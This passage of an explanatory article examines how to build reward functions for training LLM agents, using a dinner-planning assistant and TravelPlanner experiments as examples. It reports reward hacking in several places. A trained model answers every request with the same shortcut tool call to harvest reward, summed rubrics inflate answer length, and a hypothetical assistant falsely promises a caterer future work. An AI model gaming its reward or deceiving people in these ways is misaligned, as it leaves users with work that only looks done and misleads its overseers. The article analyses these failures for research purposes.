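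Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call an ambulance. Two judge models that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 94%.

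The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A model trained to increase this reward should therefore add as many items as it can.

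Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

reward = (sum of the weights of the complete groups) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

For our dinner, one group might require that the assistant orders a nut-free dish, gets the kitchen to confirm how it avoids contamination, and makes sure that the dish reaches the right guest. If the assistant misses just one of these, the guest could still end up in hospital, but an equally weighted sum would give it two thirds of the reward. With grouping, the value of improving one criterion depends on how often the others are met. If the criteria are independent and the other two are each met half the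 time, making the third more likely by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the other two are each met 90% of the time, it adds 0.081.

ProRubric scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, better than the summed reward on both but far below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness. It still adds up the groups' rewards, so a model can get a higher reward by writing more, and the trained model's answers were about three times as long as before training.

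The study's controls help to separate the effect of the aggregation rule from other explanations:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Summed, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Summed, with one added criterion about appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
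| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, and neither did tripling the weight of the critical criteria and giving the trivial ones none. A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the aggregation rule contributed to the problem.

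The evidence for gates in particular is weaker, because one overall rating did as well as ProRubric, and so did partial credit within each group. The researchers therefore claim only that scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results is harmful, not that requiring every criterion is the best rule. Adding one criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking recovered nearly as much as grouping did. Combining that criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, so the choice of criteria matters as well as the formula for combining their scores.

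The researchers got better results than all of these with a simpler method, training the model to imitate example answers that were each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Using the rubric to choose good examples seems to have done less harm than using it as a reward to maximise. But the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

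The effect of summing rewards also varied by subject. On a common set of criteria for appropriateness, it lowered the score by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative and practical writing. An assistant that arranges dinners could fall anywhere in this range. A cost score would partly discourage it from buying extras, but emails are free, so a summed rubric could easily teach it to send the guests far too many.

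All the main results depend on language models as judges. The judge agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure), but less well on complex answers. Two judges given no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. The study also tested only single replies, whereas a doctor assessing a feverish baby, or a good event organiser, would begin by asking questions.

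### Moving weight to whatever is still failing

A designer can also keep the sum and change its weights during training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, point out that easy criteria, such as fluent writing, soon reach high scores while hard ones lag behind. Fixed weights continue to reward the easy ones. Their method estimates how well the current attempts satisfy each criterion, giving more influence to the attempts with higher rewards. This produces a number P between 0 and 1, and the new weight is proportional to

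w × (1 − P + ε)²

where w is the original weight and ε is a small constant. If the venue is at 0.9 and food is at 0.5, and both began with the same weight, food now has about 25 times the weight of the venue.

We can apply a simplified version to our three plans, using the plain average of each concern's scores as P. The weights become about 0.53 for cost, 0.39 for food, and 0.04 each for attendance and venue. Plan B then scores highest with 0.70, against 0.63 for Plan A and 0.43 for Plan C. For the same scores, separate normalisation instead increases the influence of attendance and venue, because their scores vary least. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) combines the two ideas by adjusting GDPO's separate advantages according to how close each objective is to being satisfied.

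Huang and colleagues tested their method on three models and six benchmarks. It raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. On general tasks with the smallest model, the share of attempts that passed hard criteria rose from 39% to 47%, while the share for easy criteria stayed at about 88%. The answers were also about 20% shorter. In one example, a user asked for role play in the first person. A fluent and detailed answer that didn't follow this instruction scored higher under fixed weights, but an answer that followed it scored higher under the new weights.

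Shifting weights could cause trouble if a concern is failing because it is impossible to satisfy. If no restaurant in town can feed 40 people well for 2,000 pounds, the method will keep adding weight to food or cost at the expense of everything else. A trivial criterion that the assistant always fails, such as finding a live harpist, would also gain weight, because the method raises the weight of low-scoring criteria regardless of their importance.

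### Choosing between sums and gates

The *Focal Reward* experiments also provide the best evidence for plain sums. Two of the comparison methods were a veto, which applies hard rules before the other criteria count, and a rule that emphasises the lowest score. A sum with equal weights beat both on all six benchmarks with all three models. The largest model averaged 65.5 with the sum, 61.4 with the veto and 61.3 with the lowest-score rule.

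The *Focal Reward* and ProRubric studies measured different things, so their apparently conflicting results may be compatible. One of the six benchmarks in the *Focal Reward* study was HealthBench, whose detailed criteria correspond to coverage. In the ProRubric study, coverage also rose under the summed reward, and the fall in appropriateness was visible only on criteria that training had not used. The *Focal Reward* study may have missed a similar fall. But ProRubric's groups are much milder than a veto over the whole reward, so its success doesn't show that a veto would work.

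Sums have some clear advantages. A host can read the weights as exchange rates, and any improvement on any concern raises the score. Under the minimum rule, filling every seat at Plan A's dinner would not raise its score, which depends only on the food. Under the product rule, only a lower bill could raise Plan C's score. Gates also produce more groups with identical scores, which give GRPO no training signal. In ProRubric, when all the criteria were put in a single group, about two thirds of the training groups gave no signal for this reason.

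Gates are also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose a dinner meets all ten criteria in a group and the judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently. With a sum, the dinner loses 5% of its reward on average. With a gate, a single mistake cancels the credit for the whole group, so the dinner gets full credit with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Smaller groups reduce this problem, since a group of three would get its credit 86% of the time.

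For the retirement dinner, it would be reasonable to gate only the few requirements that nothing else can make up for and add up the rest. If a plan must score at least 0.5 on both food and cost before its average counts, plans A and C get zero and Plan B gets 0.70. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* is stricter about such requirements, calling it "simply unacceptable" to put a weight on an ethical constraint. A gate meets this standard when ranking plans, but it gives an inexperienced assistant little to learn from if all its early attempts fail.

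A designer might therefore let a plan that fails the gate keep a tenth of its average. Plan A would then score 0.075 and Plan C 0.07, a large enough difference for GRPO to use. But if every attempt in a group is unsafe, GRPO will still reinforce the best of them. It would be better to give this partial credit for progress towards passing the gate, such as asking the kitchen about nuts, than for the quality of the room.

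## Partial credit or all-or-nothing: experiments on travel planning

An assistant that fails most of its early attempts needs partial credit to learn, but partial credit can also reward the wrong plan. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from experiments on travel planning, the task most similar to event planning that researchers have studied in depth.

Many of these studies use TravelPlanner, a benchmark that a team at Ohio State University released in 2024. One of its harder requests is for a seven-day trip for two people from Albuquerque to three cities in Texas, with no flights, a $5,000 budget and rooms that allow smoking. The agent looks up flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a database of nearly four million records, then writes a daily itinerary.

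A program checks the itinerary against two lists of constraints. The *stated* constraints come from the request and cover the budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and transport. The *unstated* ones, which the benchmark calls commonsense constraints, are eight rules that apply to every trip. For example, the travellers shouldn't eat at the same restaurant twice, and the agent can't book two nights at a place that requires three. An itinerary passes only if it satisfies every constraint on both lists.

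An agent can satisfy most of the constraints and still rarely pass. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied 81% of the unstated constraints and 75% of the stated ones, but only 21% of its itineraries passed. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In one test in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), letting an agent refine its itineraries raised the pass rate from 25% to 35%, while the share of unstated constraints it satisfied fell from 89% to 81%. A reward based only on that share would have favoured the version with the lower pass rate.

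Planning a trip resembles arranging the retirement dinner in that both involve a budget, preferences and choices that affect each other. But a restaurant might cancel and guests can decline an invitation, while the hotels in TravelPlanner's database never cancel. TravelPlanner also scores only the plan, because nobody takes the trip. The benchmark *TripTailor* responded to this second problem. It criticises earlier benchmarks for checking constraints without assessing overall quality, and reports that fewer than 10% of the itineraries from the best models of the time were as good as human ones.

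### Planner-R1 and three densities of reward

Zhu and colleagues, who work at LinkedIn, trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (8B and 32B). They used GRPO with groups of eight attempts and only 180 training requests. Their reward is

reward = F × (λ₁u + λ₂s + λ₃U + λ₄S + λ₅P)

F is 1 if the itinerary has a valid format and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a gate. The shares of unstated and stated constraints satisfied are u and s. U is 1 if all the unstated constraints hold, S is 1 if all the stated ones hold, and P is 1 if both do. The λs are weights, and Zhu and colleagues compared three sets of them:

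- The *dense* reward sets all five weights to 1, so every constraint satisfied earns something.
- The *category* reward keeps only U, S and P, so a plan earns nothing until it satisfies a whole list.
- The *success-only* reward keeps only P.

They also tried a *curriculum* that began with the dense reward, then switched to the category reward, and finally to the success-only reward. The table shows the percentage of test itineraries that passed, averaged over five training runs of 500 steps each.

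| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Dense | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Category | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| Success only | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Curriculum | 27.1 | 47.0 |

The smaller model needed partial credit. Three of its five runs collapsed with the category reward, and all five collapsed with the success-only reward. Before training, it produced no valid itineraries on the test set, so it probably earned the success-only reward too rarely to learn from it.

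The published averages also suggest how the category reward failed. Nearly all the itineraries from those five runs had a valid format, and 49% satisfied every stated constraint, slightly more than with the dense reward. But only 30% satisfied every unstated constraint, and the spread across runs is consistent with three scoring near zero and two near 75%. The three collapsed runs seem to have learned to earn the point for the stated constraints but not the other two points.

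The larger model did about equally well with every reward. The 95% confidence intervals for its four averages ranged from ±7 to ±14 percentage points, too wide to show which reward was best. Its starting pass rate of 0.6% may have been high enough for it to learn from an all-or-nothing reward. If all requests were equally hard, about one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a success at that rate.

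With the dense reward and much longer training, the 8B and 32B models scored almost the same, at 56.4% and 56.9%. Cost, which depends on every other choice in the itinerary, remained a common failure for both.

### STAR and some small differences

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026) reports a similar comparison, using a training method called STAR. The researchers trained three smaller models from the Qwen2.5 series on about 1,000 artificial requests. Their rewards match those of Zhu and colleagues, and they call the dense one "SUM". The table again gives the percentage of test itineraries that passed.

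| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense (SUM) | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Category | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The researchers conclude that the best reward depends on model size, with the curriculum suiting small models and the dense reward suiting the 7B model. They also conclude that rewarding only success is suboptimal, because it never gave the best results.

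Most of the differences are too small to support this. With 1,000 test requests and a pass rate of about 62%, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly

√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A difference should therefore be at least 4 points or so before we take it seriously. At 7B, the dense reward beat success only by 1.9 points. At 1.5B, the same three rewards that span 5.8 points at 7B (dense, success only and curriculum) are within 1.8 points of each other.

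This calculation accounts only for chance in which requests are in the test. Training the same model again with the same reward can give a different result, and the researchers report no repeated STAR runs. In Planner-R1, single runs of the 32B model with the dense reward typically differed from their average by about 6 points. If the STAR runs varied as much, even the gap between the dense reward and the curriculum at 7B could be due to chance. The STAR runs may have varied less, but we can't tell without repeats.

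The fact that the success-only reward never came first is also weak evidence against it. If all four rewards were equally good, each would have a (3/4)³, or about 42%, chance of not coming first at any of the three sizes.

Other choices had much larger effects. Reinforcement learning with any of the rewards roughly tripled the 7B model's pass rate. A 3B model trained with the curriculum on a mix of easy, medium and hard requests reached 49.9%, while one trained only on easy requests reached 45.3% and one trained only on hard requests reached 25.9%. Developers training an assistant to arrange dinners should probably include some easy requests, whichever reward they use.

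Training with the dense reward may also hurt performance outside travel planning. The 7B model answered 41.9% of general search questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 36.7% after training with the dense reward. The researchers attribute the drop to overly dense rewards, but density alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the success-only reward also lowered the score, to 38.7%, while the category reward raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

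### Why STAR's small models could learn from success alone

The success-only reward raised STAR's 1.5B model to 33.8% but left an 8B model at zero in Planner-R1, most likely because the STAR models could already complete some requests when reinforcement learning began. The researchers had first trained them to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger DeepSeek model, which raised the 1.5B model's pass rate from zero to 6.9%. At that rate, if all requests were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success about 44% of the time. For the 7B model, the figure would be 83%.

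Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, had the same problem with another 8B model. The model never succeeded at TravelPlanner, even with hints taken from a stronger model's solutions, so they judged direct reinforcement learning unfeasible and first trained it to imitate successful attempts.

However, none of these studies trained the same small model on success alone both with and without the head start. The setups also differed in output format. Planner-R1 required the model to write its itinerary in a strict format, while STAR let it write in ordinary language and used a second model to convert the result. Some of the untrained Qwen3 model's failures may therefore have been formatting errors. STAR also had more than five times as many training requests.

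For an assistant that arranges dinners, imitation could replace some of the partial credit. If records show how human organisers arranged successful dinners, the assistant could first learn to copy what the organisers did and then learn from a stricter reward.

### Do the different weights lead to the same best plan?

Zhu and colleagues write that all three of their weightings preserve the same optimal policy. If so, a designer could choose the weights purely to speed up learning, without changing the goal.

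The claim is correct for TravelPlanner, which ensures that each request has at least one itinerary that meets every requirement. Such an itinerary earns the maximum score from each reward, which is 5 points for the dense reward, 3 for the category reward and 1 for the success-only reward. No itinerary that misses a requirement can reach these scores. An agent that always finds a perfect itinerary is therefore optimal under all three.

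But a host can easily ask for something impossible. Suppose the host of the retirement dinner states four requirements: a particular Friday, seats for 40, a safe dish for the guest with the nut allergy, and a bill of at most 2,000 pounds. Four more go without saying: the room is warm, the kitchen is open at dinner time, everyone can hear the speeches, and the guests can get home afterwards. No venue in town meets all eight. The best three score as follows:

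| | Stated | Unstated | Dense | Category | Success only | Dense, double weight on stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (300 pounds over budget) | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2.75 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Pub (no safe dish) | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2.75 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Village hall (bad acoustics, no late bus) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |

The dense reward is highest for the hotel and the pub. It scores them equally because overspending by 300 pounds and endangering a guest each count as one missed requirement. The category reward is the same for all three venues, and the success-only reward gives the assistant no reason to prefer any of them to booking nothing. Doubling λ₂ and λ₄, the weights on the stated requirements, gives the village hall the highest score (last column). So when no plan meets every requirement, the choice of venue depends on the weights.

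A good assistant would tell the host that the request is impossible and ask what to give up, but none of these rewards gives credit for that. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, does test whether agents recognise the limits of what they can do.

The weights can matter even when a perfect plan exists, if the assistant can't be sure of carrying it out. Suppose one restaurant meets all eight requirements but has a 70% chance of cancelling at the last minute. The assistant would then have to settle for somewhere that meets half of each list, which the dense reward scores at 1. Booking this restaurant has an expected dense reward of

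0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

which is less than the hotel's 2.75. But the success-only reward gives the risky restaurant 0.3 and the hotel 0, so it favours the risk. TravelPlanner avoids this situation because its restaurants can't cancel.

Even on TravelPlanner, the claim is about an ideal agent. A model that succeeds on 40% of requests still writes failing itineraries for the other 60%, and the weights affect which of those itineraries get reinforced in training.

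### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the task

A designer can add rewards for progress without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) called this method *potential-based shaping* in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ, which gives each situation a number for how promising it is. The extra reward for each step is

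extra reward = γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Take γ = 1 and an episode that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, and so on up to sₙ. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because all the terms in the middle cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same derivation with discounting, where the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every attempt begins in the same situation, so the starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If the potential is also zero wherever an attempt can end, the extra rewards change every attempt's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This is true whether or not a perfect dinner exists, and however likely a restaurant is to cancel.

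The condition about endings is essential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one, so any potential left at the end would bias the total.

The earlier example of earning 0.01 for each guest who accepts has this form. The potential is 0.01 times the number of acceptances, and it returns to zero when the final score subtracts whatever remains.

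Ng and colleagues also showed that some well-known failures came from extra rewards that did not have this form. In one earlier experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got rewards for moving towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles and collect them repeatedly.

They also proved a partial converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, extra rewards for steps must have the potential-based form to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. Planner-R1's partial credit does not have this form, because the agent keeps the credit at the end. Planner-R1's claim therefore needs the further assumption that the agent can always achieve a perfect plan.

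*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of the guarantee: if the only original reward is for reaching a goal, then even with shaping, every episode that misses the goal ends up with the same return. The paper's method gives up the guarantee in the hope of learning faster.

Shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it changes the totals of all attempts equally and so leaves every advantage the same. It can help only an algorithm that uses the rewards for individual steps, such as one with a critic. A developer who uses ordinary GRPO and wants near misses to count has to let the agent keep some partial credit and accept that the weights on that credit may then affect the goal.

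### The same answer to every request

Partial credit was also easy for one model to exploit. Penaloza and colleagues first trained a 4B model on TravelPlanner with the benchmark's graded scoring, which checked the hard constraints only after an itinerary satisfied all the easy ones. The model's scores rose steadily on both training and test requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it responded to every request in the same way.

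In the published example, the model did no research. It passed a summary of the request to a tool called Planner, asking for an itinerary with three cities, flights, accommodation and attractions within the budget. Using this tool ended the conversation and, with the right wording, reliably earned a high reward, nearly all of it from easy constraints.

The original scoring encouraged this shortcut. The model gained no credit for satisfying a hard constraint unless it also satisfied every easy one, so the scoring did little to encourage the research that hard constraints require. The model may also have satisfied some easy constraints by default. For example, an itinerary with no restaurants satisfies a rule against repeating restaurants.

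The researchers fixed the problem by pairing each easy constraint with a related hard one, which the new scoring checks as soon as the easy one is met. For example, it checks the dietary requirements once the agent has booked a restaurant. For the dinner, an assistant could earn credit for a safe dish once it had booked a caterer, even if it had not yet sent any invitations. Credit for a hard constraint no longer depends on meeting every easy one, so the assistant has a reason to work on the difficult requirements from the start.

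*HyperMCTS* (2026) uses a reward to search for good plans and avoids giving credit for constraints that hold by default. It scores itineraries on eight aspects of common sense and gives credit for an aspect only if at least one check applied and all applicable checks passed. These eight aspects make up half of the reward. The other half is all or nothing and depends on the user's personal requirements.

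Removing an opportunity to cheat can also be simpler than changing the reward. When Penaloza and colleagues trained models on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they removed the tool for transferring a customer to a human because having it consistently led to reward hacking. That works in a benchmark, but an assistant arranging a real dinner should be able to hand a problem to the host.

### Current scores, and benchmarks for events

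STAR's 62.8% is the highest pass rate among the trained models described here. Even modest-sized models now do far better than GPT-5's 21%, but GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do.

Enforcing some constraints outside the reward can also help agents. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) used one copy of an 8B model to divide a trip into days and other copies to plan the days in parallel. An ordinary program tracked the shared budget and rejected any booking that would exceed it. The system reached 52.65% on the test set and beat an agent that used the same model and tools but planned the days in sequence by 8.67 points. Each copy's reward combined the result of the whole trip with a part specific to its own job.

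Systems that rely even more on explicit structure score higher still. Zhu and colleagues cite one that reached 93.9% by translating requests into logical formulas for a separate program to solve. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes another structured system, which Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner Easy* lists at 98.33% and its *Planning on TravelPlanner Medium* at 93.33%. Both Wizwand scores are consistent with 60 requests per level, the number in the benchmark's smaller validation set, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on the test set of 1,000.

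If a host could write every requirement as a formula, such a program would probably be a better choice than any reward. It could find a venue with 40 seats for under 2,000 pounds, but it couldn't apply a requirement that nobody had written down. Agents also struggle when they have to infer what someone wants. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to work out travellers' preferences from their past clicks, favourites and bookings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, satisfied every constraint in only 0.5% of the hardest tasks.

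Several recent benchmarks and training environments involve events, but they cover only parts of the job:

- *AgentOmnia* (2026) includes a simulated platform for planning corporate events, where an agent can search for venues by capacity, budget and location and for suppliers by rating. An event's record lists its budget, venue, suppliers and agenda, but has no field for guests.
- *ProEvent* (2026) is about scheduling. Its conversations involve proposing, changing and cancelling events.
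- *WebForge* (2026) has a task in which an agent books a wedding venue for 80 guests. The agent compares a price calendar with a chart of when the white roses bloom, picks a date, and reports the confirmation code and total cost.
- *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception in long tasks, simulates a series of jobs for organising an event. They include confirming speakers, designing up to 120 welcome kits at $8 to $12 each, and writing instructions for volunteers. The results are documents.

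An all-or-nothing reward suits the wedding task, because the confirmation code and the cost are either right or wrong. However, an agent could earn the full reward even if half the guests were unable to attend the wedding.

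## What the listed concerns leave out

Our list of concerns for the retirement dinner has gaps too. Suppose one of the 40 guests uses a wheelchair. A restaurant reached only by stairs could score full marks for food, venue and cost, and lose only a fortieth of the attendance score. We could add access as a fifth concern, but the list would still omit others, such as whether the speeches keep the neighbours awake.

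An agent can exploit an omission without bad intent. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the agent never observes the true goal, so it cannot see the gap between that goal and the written reward. Better agents make the problem worse because they exploit such gaps more effectively and people trust them with more important work.

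### Access for a wheelchair user

Omissions do the most damage when listed and unlisted concerns compete for the same money or time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute has a minimum value, and increasing any of them uses up a shared resource. The reward includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as possible.

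Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. The proof is that if a plan still spends money on access, the agent could raise the reward by moving a pound from access to food, so that plan does not have the highest reward.

For the dinner, let s be the pounds spent on food and the room, and a the pounds spent on access, such as a ramp and an adapted taxi. Together they can't exceed 2,000. Suppose that

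listed score = √(s ÷ 2,000)

host's value = √(s ÷ 2,000) + 0.5 × √(a ÷ 2,000)

The square roots mean that each extra pound helps less than the one before. The assistant starts from a draft plan with 600 pounds unspent.

| Plan | Food and room | Access | Listed score | Host's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | £1,000 | £400 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Best for the host | £1,600 | £400 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Some money taken from access | £1,800 | £200 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
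| Nothing spent on access | £2,000 | £0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cheaper room upstairs | worth £2,200 | no way in | 1.05 | 0.55 |

At first, the assistant improves the dinner by spending the spare 600 pounds. After that, it can raise the listed score only by spending less on access, and the host's value falls. In the fourth row, the waiters have to lift the guest over the doorstep. In the last row, the assistant has moved the dinner to an upstairs room that costs 200 pounds less and spent the savings on food. The guest can't get in, which we assume the host values at −0.5.

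### How much worse the result can get

Unlike the first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the person ends up worse off, under an extra condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually produce this condition. When it holds, optimising any incomplete reward eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, provided that some attribute the reward leaves out can fall low enough.

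We can see why by fixing a level of utility and considering the set of achievable states that are at least that good for the person. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest reward in this set. From there, the agent can reduce an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, which raises the reward further. The states with the highest rewards overall are therefore outside the set, where the person's utility is below that level.

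They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the reward includes only two of these, the system eventually leaves the designers worse off than when it started, whichever two they choose.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to the second theorem. The first is that the minimum may not be low enough. In our example, spending on access can't go below zero, so if the assistant has to stay on the ground floor, it ends with a plan worth 1.00 to the host, still better than the draft. The second is that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, though it seems reasonable to think there is a limit to how bad a dinner can be.

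Neth proposes a different condition, *actual balance*, which holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When it holds, full optimisation leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. Our example meets the condition if the upstairs room is available, because no menu would make up for shutting out the guest who uses a wheelchair. The case would be even clearer if that guest were the person retiring.

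These results describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. An assistant whose training stops early might still be in the first two rows of the table.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse is to require the agent to leave unmentioned attributes unchanged. The assistant would then keep the 400 pounds for access, and it would find the host's best plan only because the draft already allocated the right amount. Somebody would also have to specify what counts as a change, since an assistant that isn't allowed to change anything can't book a room.

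Another remedy is for the person to keep revising the reward to include whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement if the agent moves slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, the strategy with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately. Combining both remedies leads to the best achievable state, but Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters. If we could do that, we would hardly need an incomplete reward. Neth more modestly suggests that we stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse, though in the dinner example the host might not notice until the guest arrives at the stairs.

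### What economists know about paying for results

Employers had this problem long before AI developers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The paper also cites a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

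Their formal example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. For a fixed fee, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it between speed and detail however the owner asks. But with any bonus for speed, the builder will spend no time on detail, because working on speed earns more money, so the owner does best to offer no bonus.

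They also show that restrictions can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. An employer who can't tell how well an employee works may do better to limit the employee's other activities on company time. For the dinner, we could forbid upstairs rooms without a lift, which would be easier than scoring access.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday probably won't mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts have such gaps because people can't think of everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. Parties sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. The paper argues that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, and that it may be better to weaken or omit a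 reward for something easy to measure when another goal is hard to measure. For instance, a host who can't score access might give the assistant little or no reward for saving money.

The parallel between a worker and an AI agent fails in some important ways. A worker has their own interests, such as income and leisure, so the employer has to compensate them for effort. An AI agent, at least in principle, has no such interests to begin with, and its designer chooses its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference, but note that a conflict still arises once the written reward differs from what people want.

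The fixed wage has no direct equivalent either, because equal rewards provide no training signal in GRPO. The closest equivalent is probably to train less on the measurable reward, so that the assistant keeps more of its earlier behaviour.

Human contracts include terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying a worker to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, getting fired or feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

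### If the assistant partly shares the host's goal

So far we have assumed that the assistant cares only about the written reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's ideas to an agent that has partly absorbed what people want. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the written reward drives its behaviour. The agent's weight on an unlisted concern is then

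(1 − λ) × the concern's true weight

They prove that the agent puts too little effort into unlisted concerns whenever λ is above zero, and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any training method.

However, the amount of neglect depends heavily on λ. Suppose the reward gives food and the room their correct weight but omits access. Using the formulas from our example, the assistant would spend the following on access:

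| λ | Spending on access |
|---|---|
| 0 | £400 |
| 0.1 | £337 |
| 0.5 | £118 |
| 1 | £0 |

The theorem proves that some distortion is inevitable, but it could be small. An assistant with λ = 0.1, for example, would neglect access only slightly, and the host might never notice.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. If the budget for checks grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of things that someone checks falls towards zero. This assumes that each check covers only one thing, which seems too pessimistic for events. Asking guests whether they could get in, hear the speeches and eat the food would catch many bad interactions between tools without listing any of them.

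### Four kinds of gap

Adding another concern to the list fixes only one kind of gap.

| Gap | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the concern | Wheelchair access | Add it |
| The measure is a poor stand-in | Sign-ups count as attendance | Count the people at the tables |
| The judge can't observe it | The assistant falsely promises the caterer more work, by phone | Record the call or ask the caterer |
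| The harm appears after scoring | Guests fall ill two days later | Score later |

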